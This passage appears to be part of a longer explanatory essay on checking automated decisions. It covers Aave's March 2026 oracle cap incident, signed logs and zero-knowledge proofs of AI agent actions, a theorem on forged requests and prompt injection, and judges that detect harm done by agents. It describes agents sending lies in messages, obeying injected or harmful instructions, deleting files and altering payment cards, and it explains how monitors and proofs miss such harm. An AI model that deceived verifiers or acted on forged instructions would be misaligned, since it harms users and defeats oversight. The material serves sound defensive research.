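When AWS's product builds a policy, it also produces a fidelity report, which breaks the source document into numbered statements and links every rule to the statements that support it. The report gives the policy two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much of the document the rules cover and one for how accurately they represent it. If the rules left out a footnote about joint applications, a good report would show that no rule uses it. This is more helpful than a single verdict because a reviewer can see which sentence is missing. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue for the same approach in mathematics in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. They have labelled 4,982 links between phrases and parts of formulas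 so that others can test automatic graders.

The scores are still estimates. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to look for mistranslations in 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were correct. The models did worst at detecting formulas that misrepresented the mathematics. They can still help decide what a person should read first, and newer models may well do better.

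A customer can test a policy by writing question-and-answer pairs, recording the finding each should produce, and rerunning them after every change. The product can also generate scenarios from the rules, such as an applicant with a score of 690 who does not qualify, for the customer to judge whether they could really happen. An and colleagues point out that no language model has to translate these scenarios, so a surprising one must come from a mistake in the rules. But the generator can only combine variables that the policy already has, so it will never produce a couple with two scores. A handwritten question about a couple would expose the gap, but only if someone thinks to write one.

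Having three models do the translation and requiring them to agree removes some random errors. In An and colleagues' test, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. It also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Agreement is weak evidence that a translation is correct when all the models read the same misleading description of a variable. For example, given the description "the applicant's credit score", all three might choose 710.

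Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a different kind of repetition on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. By a separate measure, the English reconstruction drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original rule when the formulas were not equivalent as when they were. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to recheck the translation, but a match does not prove it correct, because an error in the first translation can persist through the later ones. If the first formula omits the footnote, the English made from it can omit the footnote too, and the second formula will then match the first. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes to avoid this dependence on language models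 by using a fixed procedure to derive the possible readings of a sentence and comparing those with the translation.

Lean can print every axiom that a proof depends on, which exposes invented assumptions and unfinished proofs. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because the proofs used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The list would not have exposed the 34 shortcuts in the research swarm, because those were in definitions, which are not axioms. It also doesn't reveal a vacuous rule, one whose conditions can never be met. A solver can test for that, and AWS's product warns when a translated statement is always true or always false regardless of the policy.

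A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this is manageable because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. They mention a formalization in kinetic theory, a branch of physics, in which a human reviewer noticed that Lean had accepted a theorem about a class of functions that contained only the zero function. AWS helps reviewers by displaying each rule in structured English, which it produces from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce new mistakes.

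An and colleagues say that reading every rule carefully gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when there are many rules with complicated interactions. A reviewer who reads only the rules may also miss the couple's problem, because each existing rule looks correct and the error is a missing rule. To find it, the reviewer has to check that each requirement in the lender's document appears in the policy. If the document is ambiguous, only someone who knows the business can decide what it should mean. This review is optional in AWS's product.

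## A false price from an authorised source: Aave, March 2026

A faithfully translated rule still gives wrong answers if its premises are false. On 10 March 2026, the lending service Aave liquidated about $26 million of its customers' collateral because an automated update had undervalued it by 2.85%. The update came from an authorised sender and passed every check. Nobody had broken into the system, and the market had not moved.

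### How Aave values a loan

Aave consists of programs, known as smart contracts, that run on Ethereum and other blockchains. They take deposits and make loans without any staff deciding individual cases. A borrower first hands over collateral, and the contracts then track a ratio that Aave's *Health Factor* defines as:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

Somebody who deposits $10,000 of ETH, Ethereum's currency, with a threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000 has a health factor of 1.33. If the health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying some of the debt in exchange for collateral of the same value plus a bonus. This protects depositors, who would lose money if a loan exceeded the value of its collateral.

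The contracts have no direct access to market prices, so they depend on a *price oracle*, a service that supplies outside prices to programs on a blockchain. The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token that represents ETH that its owner has committed to securing the Ethereum network. The commitment earns rewards, so each wstETH exchanges for a slowly growing amount of ETH. To price wstETH, Aave multiplies the dollar price of ETH by this exchange rate, which was about 1.2289 on the day of the incident.

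### A cap on implausible prices

The exchange rate itself could be false. When BGD Labs, which maintained much of Aave's code, proposed its *Correlated-asset price oracle*, an outside developer warned that, for two similar tokens, whoever held a single private key could report any exchange rate. The key holder could inflate the rate, borrow against the overvalued collateral and leave Aave with over $100 million in losses.

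BGD's answer was a plausibility check. The wstETH rate had been growing by 3–5% a year, so a sudden jump of 20% would almost certainly be an error or an attack. *Price Cap Adapters*, the documentation for the contract that applies the check, gives the formula:

cap = reference ratio + growth per second × seconds since the reference timestamp

The growth per second is the reference ratio times a yearly growth limit, divided by the number of seconds in a year. Aave then uses the current rate or the cap, whichever is smaller. The reference ratio and its timestamp should record a real exchange rate from the recent past, usually a week or two earlier.

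If nobody updates this pair, the cap drifts upwards, because the growth limit is deliberately generous. For wstETH, the limit was 9.68% a year, according to Chaos Labs' *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025). The stored ratio, 1.1572, dated from early 2024. By March 2026 the formula would have put the cap at about 1.39, so an attacker could have inflated the price by 13% before the cap had any effect. BGD had recommended updating the pair every month or two.

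### What the "risk agent" was

Chaos Labs, Aave's main contractor for risk management, proposed to automate these updates. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* gave a new "CAPO Risk Agent" permission to change the caps for 14 assets on Ethereum. Software on Chaos Labs' servers calculates new values and publishes them on the blockchain. A contract called the Agent Hub collects them, and a smaller agent contract checks them against fixed limits and writes them into the cap. Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous commentary, reports that the March update took effect one block after publication, without human review.

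The process was therefore fully automatic, but nothing published suggests that it used machine learning. Chaos Labs' proposal describes statistical rules under which the software reads an earlier value of the reference ratio from the token's own contract and derives the growth limit from recent yields. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the code on Chaos Labs' servers is closed. The incident is evidence about automated decisions in general, but the same limits would have accepted the same values from a language model.

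### The update of 10 March

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) gives most of the figures. Live Bitcoin News' *Aave Fixes stETH Oracle Bug That Triggered $700K in Liquidations* adds some steps from a thread by Omer Goldberg, a co-founder of Chaos Labs.

1. At 11:46 UTC, Chaos Labs' software calculated that the exchange rate seven days earlier had been 1.2282. Moving the reference ratio there from 1.1572 meant raising it by 6.1%.
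2. The contracts allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days, so they refused.
3. The software asked for the highest permitted value and submitted that instead: 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919.
4. No such limit applied to the timestamp, which moved all the way to 3 March.
5. The contract added seven days of growth to 1.1919 and arrived at a cap of about 1.1939.
6. The true rate, 1.2289, was above the cap, so Aave used 1.1939.

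With a yearly growth limit of 9.68%, the fifth step gives 1.1941. The reported 1.1939 fits a limit of about 8.7%. The agent was also allowed to cut the limit by a tenth in one update, which would explain the difference.

An underpricing of 2.85% is harmless to most borrowers. The people it hurt were using Efficiency Mode, which permits much larger loans when the collateral and the debt normally move together. Take a borrower with 100 wstETH, a debt of 115 ETH and a threshold of 95% (an invented case):

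- at the true rate, 122.89 × 0.95 ÷ 115 = 1.015, which is safe
- at the capped rate, 119.39 × 0.95 ÷ 115 = 0.986, which allows liquidation

A fall in the dollar price of ETH would not have endangered this borrower, because it reduces the collateral and the debt by the same proportion. The affected positions were already close to their thresholds, as Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, pointed out, but only an error in the exchange rate made that dangerous.

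Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. They paid 0.035 ETH less than each token was worth, about 383 ETH less in total, and also received bonuses. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding the borrowers about 513 ETH. After recoveries, the cost to the Aave DAO, the token holders who govern the service, was about 317 ETH.

Chaos Labs stressed that Aave had incurred no bad debt (loans without enough collateral to cover them). As a forum member replied, bad debt had never been the risk. Pricing collateral too high endangers lenders, while pricing it too low endangers borrowers.

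### Every check passed

In a later proposal, LlamaRisk, a risk-analysis group that the DAO partly funds, lists the rules the cap contract applies to new values. The table combines these rules with the limits on the agent and Aave's ordinary lending rule.

| Check | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An authorised oracle and an agent with permission to change the cap | Both were genuine |
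| Timing | Three days between the agent's updates | This was its first |
| Size of change | At most 3% | 1.2282 was refused and 1.1919 accepted |
| Reference ratio | Above zero and no higher than the current rate | 1.1919 is below 1.2289 |
| Timestamp | Later than the old one, past a minimum age, at most 180 days old | It was seven days old |
| Price | The smaller of the current rate and the cap | 1.1939 |
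| Liquidation | A health factor below 1 at the price supplied | Every liquidated loan had one |

The rules are meant to stop inflated prices, so they prevent a reference ratio that is too high, but none of them prevents a cap that is too low.

Each layer also relied on another for some of the checking. The cap contract's documentation describes the contract's checks as basic because only trusted parties can change the values, and it leaves further limits to later layers. BGD's original design allowed changes to these values only through DAO votes, and called for extra validation before anyone else could make them. When the agent was given that power, the main addition for the reference ratio was the 3% limit, which protects against a dishonest or hacked sender who tries to raise the cap quickly. In March, the limit turned a correct update into a false one because it reduced one of two numbers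 that had to be updated together.

### Which parts had been formally verified

Aave has paid for more formal verification than most financial software gets. Its main supplier is Certora, a company that proves properties of smart contracts. Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave's protocol-V2* (2020) covers the central lending contract and the tokens that record deposits and debts. Under Certora's *Continuous Formal Verification* (2022), Aave bought six months of continuing work for $1.7 million. Certora's list of reports also includes proofs about Aave's GHO token and several parts of Aave's fourth version. The list includes June 2024 proofs about the Risk Steward, a contract that lets risk managers change settings within limits.

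The list has no entry for Aave's cap contract or for the CAPO agent. Certora's *CLSynchronicity Price Adapter* (2022) describes a manual review of an earlier wstETH price contract, not a proof. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* states that Zellic and Hexens had audited the agent framework, and the two firms invite Certora to look at it too. None of this work covered the Chaos Labs software that chose the values.

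The harm therefore did not come from a faulty proof, and a proof about the cap contract might have changed nothing. Suppose that someone had proved that the contract always returns the smaller of the current rate and the cap. That theorem would have remained true throughout the incident. A more useful theorem would have been:

for every update u: permitted(u) → cap after u ≥ current rate

This statement is false, and anyone who tried to prove it would have found a counterexample like the March update. LlamaRisk recommends checking every new agent in a similar but informal way, by asking what happens if it sends the most extreme values its limits allow.

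### An edge case or an untested system

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree on the sequence of events but disagree about what it shows. In its follow-up to the *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but denied any flaw in its core design. It blamed a "narrow edge case" in which the reference ratio had gone more than a year without an update, leaving a gap too large to close in one step. The wstETH rate normally grows by only 0.06–0.08% a week, so the 3% limit would never come into play. Chaos Labs' oracles had previously sent over 1,200 updates to Aave without incident.

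In its response to the *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk blames Chaos Labs' software. The 3% limit was public and fixed, and the software should have produced values that worked within it. The failure was also deterministic, so a trial run would have reproduced it every time. LlamaRisk also objects that outsiders can see what the agent writes to the blockchain but not the code that produces it. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that another Chaos Labs oracle, which sets interest rates, was lowering a rate parameter under stress when the published specification required raising it. LlamaRisk has an interest in the outcome, since it asked for the power to co-sign such updates. In 2025 it had supported the plan to automate the caps. It warned then that too tight a cap would undervalue collateral, but the harm it had in mind was smaller loans, not liquidations.

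LlamaRisk's argument is stronger. Stale reference ratios were common, and they were the reason for deploying the agent. According to LlamaRisk's figures from late April, seven other assets on the agent's list had ratios on Ethereum that were between 458 and 803 days old and needed to rise by 5.4–6.7%. An update like the one in March would have put the cap below the true rate for all seven. The long record of safe updates is also weak evidence, because this agent had sent none of them. Rekt relays a report that the oracle had produced a similar mismatch a month earlier, which did no harm because the agent was not yet connected.

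### Knowing who sent a value and knowing that it is true

Chaos Labs signs its updates cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the oracle produced a value and that nobody altered it on the way, and the permission check shows that Aave had authorised the oracle to set it. Neither is evidence that the value is right, and in March an authentic update contained a wrong value. People who work on price oracles sometimes conflate authenticity with correctness. When Consensys (2020) audited two earlier Aave price contracts, it listed "Integrity/Authenticity" as a single requirement and defined it as returning the correct value.

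The proof about Ana's loan contained the premise that if the payroll company states an income, that is the income. Aave relied on a premise of the same form:

If the oracle supplies ratio r with timestamp t, the exchange rate at time t was r.

Each value was plausible by itself. The wstETH rate had been about 1.19 in January 2025, and 3 March 2026 was a sensible reference date. Only the combination was false, and Aave tested the two values separately.

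Ana's lender could not see her current payslip, but Aave had the true exchange rate all along. Each time someone asked for a price, the cap contract read the true rate and then, as its rule required, returned the lower cap instead. When the rate is above the cap, the contract's inputs are the same whether an attacker has inflated the rate or somebody has set the cap too low, so no check on those inputs can tell which has happened. Aave needed further information to distinguish the two cases.

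### Plausibility checks and what they cost

**Simulation before execution.** LlamaRisk proposes running each update on a copy of the blockchain to see whether it makes the cap take effect. Even without a copy, comparing the cap (1.1939) with the actual rate (1.2289) would have revealed the problem. Chaos Labs says it already simulated and tested its updates, but its tests had not covered a reference ratio this old. It now plans to reject any update that would put the cap below the current rate plus an allowance for growth.

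This remedy takes the least work, and it would have prevented the incident. But it relies on the current rate, and the cap is needed because that rate can't always be trusted. If an attacker has already inflated the rate, the test will reject a correct cap for being too low. The old cap then stays in force, which is much less tolerable if it has drifted for two years than if it is a month old.

Chaos Labs also intends to link the two inputs by adjusting the timestamp whenever the limit cuts back the ratio. The full update would have produced a cap of about 1.2305. With a starting ratio of 1.1919 and allowed growth of 9.68% a year, a timestamp 122 days old gives the same cap, and the contract accepts timestamps up to 180 days old. The adjusted pair would make the formula give the intended cap, but it would not record a real exchange rate, because the rate 122 days earlier was higher than 1.1919.

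A simpler rule is to refuse the whole update if any part of it exceeds a limit. Aave would then have kept its old cap of about 1.39, and nobody would have lost collateral that day. But refusing updates lets caps keep drifting. In late April the cap for sUSDe, a token linked to the dollar, was 52% above the actual rate, too high to be much of a limit. By then Aave was also losing both firms that had been discussing new safeguards. BGD's engagement ended on 1 April, and Chaos Labs announced its departure a few days later (Miller, 2026, *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements*).

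**A second source.** The market price of wstETH was available and correct, and the developers of another project noticed the discrepancy by comparing it with the price Aave was using. But Aave had avoided market prices for such tokens because a trader can move those prices when few people are trading. According to Rekt, attackers in February 2026 manipulated the market price of an asset with less than a dollar of hourly trading and took $10 million from a lending pool called YieldBlox, whose oracle had accurately reported that price. A second source is therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for replacing the first, and somebody still has to decide in advance what happens when the two disagree.

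LlamaRisk asked to co-sign updates, which would add a second judgement but not a second price. Co-signing would also slow down a system designed to react without waiting for people, although a cap that needs changing once a month can easily wait a day.

After the incident, forum members asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations whenever a price fell suspiciously. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must sometimes be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price, and that a breaker could interfere with this.

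The objection is sound against a breaker that compares only the cap with the current rate, but a breaker could also track Aave's own price. In the attack the cap is meant to stop, the reported rate jumps and the cap holds Aave's price steady, whereas in March the reported rate was steady and Aave's price fell immediately after a change of settings. A breaker could look for the March pattern and pause liquidations of wstETH until somebody had checked the update. This would be a mistake if an attacker had already exploited a loose cap, because a new, tighter cap would rightly lower the price and the breaker would delay the correction.

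Any pause in liquidations also puts lenders at risk. If wstETH really loses value, for instance because the network penalises the operators who hold the underlying ETH, bad loans grow while liquidations are on hold. Chaos Labs and the risk firm Gauntlet raised this problem in the original discussion of the cap, when the outside developer asked for protection against prices too low as well as too high. BGD postponed that protection to a later version so that it could release the upper limit sooner.

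The size of the trigger matters too. In the same month as the YieldBlox attack, according to Rekt, a configuration error led the lending service Moonwell to price a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Almost any breaker would have caught that. Aave's error was 2.85%, so a breaker set at 5% or 10% would have let it through. To protect borrowers in Efficiency Mode, the trigger would have to be smaller than the margin on their loans, which could be under 3%. A trigger that small would also stop some liquidations that should go ahead.

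## Signed records and cryptographic proofs of what an AI agent did

Aave could confirm who had sent its exchange rate, but not that the rate was right. Several designs published in 2026 attach the same kind of evidence to AI agents' actions, using signatures, tamper-evident logs and cryptographic proofs. They address a real weakness, because an agent's own account of what it did is unreliable, but each design proves less than its name suggests.

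### A contract, a gateway and a replayable record

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides an agent system into parts with separate powers. The agent only proposes actions. A gateway checks each proposal against a contract, which lists what the agent may do and until when, and signs a decision to allow or deny the proposal. An effector carries out the allowed actions and is the only part with the credentials needed to change anything. A recorder signs an entry for every step. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that previous entry.

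An execution consists of the contract C, the trace of signed entries T and a replay context R, which holds the software versions, random seeds and outside data needed to run the task again. A validator issues a certificate only if six conditions hold:

PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

- WF: the record is well formed.
- I₁: the gateway approved the start of the task under a contract that was in force.
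- I₂: for every recorded action with an effect, the gateway had signed a permission that covers it.
- I₃: no recorded effect follows from a denied action.
- I₄: every entry has a valid signature and the correct hash of the entry before it.
- I₅ₐ: the inputs each step declares match those stored for replay.

Suppose an agent has to look up how a share performed over two weeks. If it tries to place an order with a broker, the gateway blocks the order. If somebody later replaces the stored prices, the hashes no longer match. Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype by bypassing the gateway or altering the record, and the validator rejected every such trace across 10,000 trials of each kind. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution.

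All six conditions concern the record, and the record may not match what happened. The accompanying theorem therefore bounds the probability that an attacker gets a certificate for an execution that broke the rules:

probability ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible part is the chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. The other terms are the chances that an effect is missing from the record, that a step used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Rhodes and Kang give no values for them, because they depend on how well the operator manages credentials and equipment. If ε_tc is one in a thousand, the bound is at least one in a thousand, no matter how strong the cryptography is. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

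Even with all these terms at zero, the certificate shows only that the agent kept to its contract. Rhodes and Kang write, "A contract that authorizes harmful actions yields a PoE-valid harmful execution." Replay does not test the inputs, because it uses stored copies of them. A false price like the one Aave used would produce the same wrong result on every replay.

### Messages that carry evidence

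Agents also have to decide whether to believe each other. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order and says that Alice approved the refund and the software tests passed. A signature from the sending agent would not help the receiving agent decide whether to believe this, because an agent can sign false claims.

In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, the agent holds no keys. A separate service, the signer, keeps a log of the agent's tool calls that the agent can't edit. To prove a claim, the agent must attach the relevant log entries. The receiver then grades the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never treats the agent's own report as proof. Two of the statements that a receiver can establish are:

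- *Tests passed*: this exact command ran through a separate, trusted program and finished without reporting an error.
- *Approved*: the named person approved a recorded request, and that approval covers the present one.

Ghosh added the second half of the approval rule after a test in which a $5 approval had supported a request for $50.

The final test used 926 messages, of which 712 were lies of 16 kinds. Ghosh compared the protocol with simpler checks and with models of existing protocols, built from their specifications:

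| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the plain A2A protocol for agent messages | 712 |
| Only the signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| The rules of three existing protocols combined | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The protocol rejected 626 lies outright, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. Ghosh had set a target of zero acceptances, so the paper reports the ten as a failure. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a file that somebody had since overwritten. Every proof was correct, because the event had happened, but the protocol did not prove that what it showed was still true.

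A receiver can refuse old evidence, but will also refuse some honest messages as a result. Ghosh has designed an extension in which the sender must include every later entry from the same session, so that a later failure would show up. The extension would not help against a dishonest signer, or when a test command succeeds without running any useful tests. Ghosh devised the lies, so ten in 712 is not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

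*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes signed records for investigating incidents. The company that runs an agent signs a hash of each output, and when its agent hands a task to another company's agent, both companies sign the hand-over. The records then establish that the company's system released those exact bytes and that the company named as the source of the task authorised the hand-over. Without the source company's signature, a thief who stole the receiving company's key could name any company as the source. In a trial with a small local model, the records raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The records don't show that an output is true or safe. If hostile text has misled the agent, the company's system still signs the harmful output.

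### Proofs that hide the data

A log entry discloses what it records. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, apply the technique to permissions. The agent first publishes commitments, which fix its identity, request and circumstances without disclosing the details. It then proves:

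*I know a secret key, private attributes, a request and a context that match these commitments and satisfy policy P.*

The gateway separately checks that nobody has used the same proof before. The prototype, which leaves out the commitment to the context, took about 0.35 seconds to produce a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including program startup.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that authorising a request is different from executing it. The system may get permission for one request and carry out another, and the proof can't prevent this because it is generated before execution begins. Circumstances may also change between authorisation and execution, or the programmers may have encoded the policy wrongly. If several agents pass a task along, a proof for the last agent does not show that the agent stayed within the first one's authority. Each proof also covers only one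 request, so enforcing a limit on total spending requires a record of earlier payments.

Other zero-knowledge proofs concern the AI model itself. A customer who pays for answers from one model may want to know that the provider did not quietly use a cheaper one. If the provider published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the customer could rerun the calculation, but many providers keep them secret. In the arrangement that *zkComposer* (2026) describes, the server returns a proof with each answer. Let θ be the secret weights, c a published commitment to them, x the input and y the output. For a model M that gives one definite output for each input, the proof establishes:

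∃θ: commit(θ) = c ∧ M_θ(x) = y

In words, the weights committed to in c turn this input into this output. The customer still has to know that c belongs to the promised model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier checks this by comparing c with the model's announced identity before accepting the proofs for the model's layers.

Such proofs are slow to produce. For Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds per proof with the existing system zkLLM. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another system needs 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model of similar size, so a proof for a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to the model's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those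 along a path through the network. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

### Ana's loan with a valid proof

Faster proofs would not have helped Ana's lender. Suppose that the lender uses a model to decide on loans and proves every decision. Ana's pay has fallen to 2,400 euros a month, but the payroll company has signed the old figure of 3,600. The lender proves:

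∃θ: commit(θ) = c ∧ M_θ(income = 3,600, repayment = 1,100) = approve

This statement is true. Ana's real income does not appear in it, so no fact about her real income could make it false. If the model refuses applicants who earn less than three times the repayment, the lender could equally well prove:

∃θ: commit(θ) = c ∧ M_θ(income = 2,400, repayment = 1,100) = refuse

Both proofs are valid at the same time, because both calculations are correct. Neither shows which income is Ana's.

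The lender could extend the first statement with "and the payroll company signed the figure 3,600", which is also true and prevents the lender from inventing an income. But the lender still has to assume that the payroll company is right, as it did in the original proof. Requiring a recent signature wouldn't help, since the company signed the outdated figure after Ana's pay had fallen. If the proof hides Ana's income, the error is even harder to find, because an auditor who has seen her latest payslip can't notice that the two figures differ.

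### When a forged request looks like a proper one

An agent often has to act on a claim that it can't check. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If this is true, the agent should pay. Their theorem covers the case where a forged request looks exactly the same.

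Let o be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including the message, its memory and the results of any checks. Suppose that o is identical in two situations. In the first, the head approved the refund. In the second, somebody forged the claim. The agent's policy can depend only on o, so let p be the probability that it pays after observing o. Then:

- the probability of paying the forged request is p
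- the probability of refusing the proper request is 1 − p
- the two add up to p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these error rates must therefore be 50% or more. An agent that always responds to o the same way gets one of the two situations wrong every time. A more intelligent model can't do better, because nothing in o distinguishes the two.

Take an invented company that receives 1,000 such requests, 950 proper and 50 forged. At first its agent can check none of them. The company then gives it a reliable register that confirms 760 of the proper approvals. Assume the worst case for the company, in which the register can't expose any of the forged ones. The agent pays the confirmed requests and applies p to the remaining 240. On average, the results are:

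| Probability of paying an unconfirmed request | Forged requests paid | Proper requests refused, without the register | Proper requests refused, with the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 95 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 475 | 95 |
| 0 | 0 | 950 | 190 |

For the unconfirmed requests, the two error rates still add up to 1. But the company can now stop all fraud by refusing 190 proper requests instead of 950. If the register covered every approval, proper and forged requests would no longer look the same, and the theorem would not apply.

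The theorem assumes that the two situations give the agent exactly the same observations, that an attacker can produce the forged one without contradicting any verified evidence, and that there is an agreed standard for which action is right. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They justify the "always" in their title with a further, informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations and each method of verification covers only some of them.

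That argument is convincing for an assistant that handles all of somebody's email, but weaker for an agent with a narrow task. The family's travel contract, for instance, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and no email can change that. But as the theorem predicts, the agent would also refuse if the consulate really had moved its visa office to a new address.

Even when a proof is required, somebody must decide whether an email is enough to establish the premise "the head of department approved this". If it is, a forged email leads to a valid proof, and if it isn't, some proper requests fail. The log entries in Ghosh's protocol help because they change what the receiver can observe. But the ten lies that the protocol accepted show that a message citing a successful test can still look the same whether or not the test has failed since.

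### Reading the record or inspecting the result

An investigator can also look for harm after the agent has finished, either in the record of its actions or in the files and accounts it changed. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared the two methods. One judge, a language model, read the agent's instructions, all its tool calls and its final message. A second judge used the same model and definitions of harm. It saw none of this material but had read-only tools for inspecting the resulting state of the computer.

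The agents had worked in three test environments: a file system, a web browser and a set of general computer tasks. In 127 episodes that really involved harm, both judges reached a verdict:

| Environment | Harmful episodes | Both judges found the harm | Only the state judge | Only the record judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
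| General computer tasks | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The record judge found 60% of the harms and the state judge 78%. Together they found 86%.

Setia and colleagues use an invented example to show how a complete record can miss harm. An agent emails a presentation to the group its user named, which looks routine, but the group includes an outsider, and only the membership list reveals this. The record judge did worst in the browser, where a click does not show its effect as a typed command does. In one episode, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card, but the record showed only that it had saved a card. The judge also accepted actions as legitimate too readily. For 27 of its 31 misses in the file system and browser tests, its explanation was that the action was authorised, instructed or routine.

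Signing these records would not have revealed the 33 harms that only the state judge found. Nobody had tampered with the records, and the facts needed to detect those harms were either absent from them or in entries that the judge reading the records had misread.

The state judge missed different kinds of harm. In eight of the ten cases that only the record judge caught, the agent did harm by obeying an instruction it should have refused, without changing anything on the computer. In a case that both judges missed, the agent had deleted files. The record contained the command, but the state judge had no earlier snapshot, so it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another, the harmful program had not yet taken effect when the state judge ran.

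Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining the verdicts of two judges that each saw one kind. On the general computer tasks, the single judge found 69% of the harms and the separate judges found 77%. In the other environments the difference was only one or two episodes, too few to mean much. The evidence is clearer that the judge investigated less when it had a record to read. Over the same 150 episodes, the judge with both kinds of evidence inspected the computer an average of 7.4 times, compared with 18.5 for the judge that saw only the state.

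The wider coverage brought more false alarms. In 86 harmless episodes, the record judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. The state judge also reached no verdict in 26 of 75 browser episodes. Setia and colleagues used only one agent model in each environment, so the percentages may not hold for other agents.

They do not propose using the state judge as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its verdicts can vary between runs. They suggest running it once over a large set of tasks to find harms that the existing automatic checks miss. For example, a check that looks for a stolen file under one name will miss the same file under another. They would then write a cheap, fixed check for each harm. Until those checks exist, they would treat a disagreement between the judges as a reason to investigate. On the general computer tasks, excluding the episodes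 where the judges disagreed left 84% of them and cut the error rate from 20% to 15%.

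## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The designs described so far check an AI's action against records, such as a signed income or a log of tool calls. Some researchers want proofs to also cover what the action does to people, machines and living things, a goal they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Critics reply that such a proof would still be about a description of the world, and that nobody can make that description good enough for the most serious dangers.

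### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect their surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then certifies that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification according to the model. The certificate can be a full proof or a proven limit on the risk:

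Pr_W(the outcome violates S) ≤ δ

In words, if world model W is right, the probability of breaking specification S is at most δ. Ana's lender, for example, could prove only that her recorded income was at least three times her repayment. With a model of how often people lose their jobs or take pay cuts, it might prove that her chance of missing a payment within a year is below 2%.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can mix these levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

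Because any model may be wrong, the proposal adds two safeguards. While the AI runs, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The backup is needed because just switching off a self-driving car's controller, for example, would be dangerous. The operator can also approve the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop.

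### The claim that there is no other way

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had claimed more boldly in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread it with drones. In their plan, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. Secure hardware would check the proofs, and ordinary code with proofs attached would replace most neural networks in powerful deployed systems.

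Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

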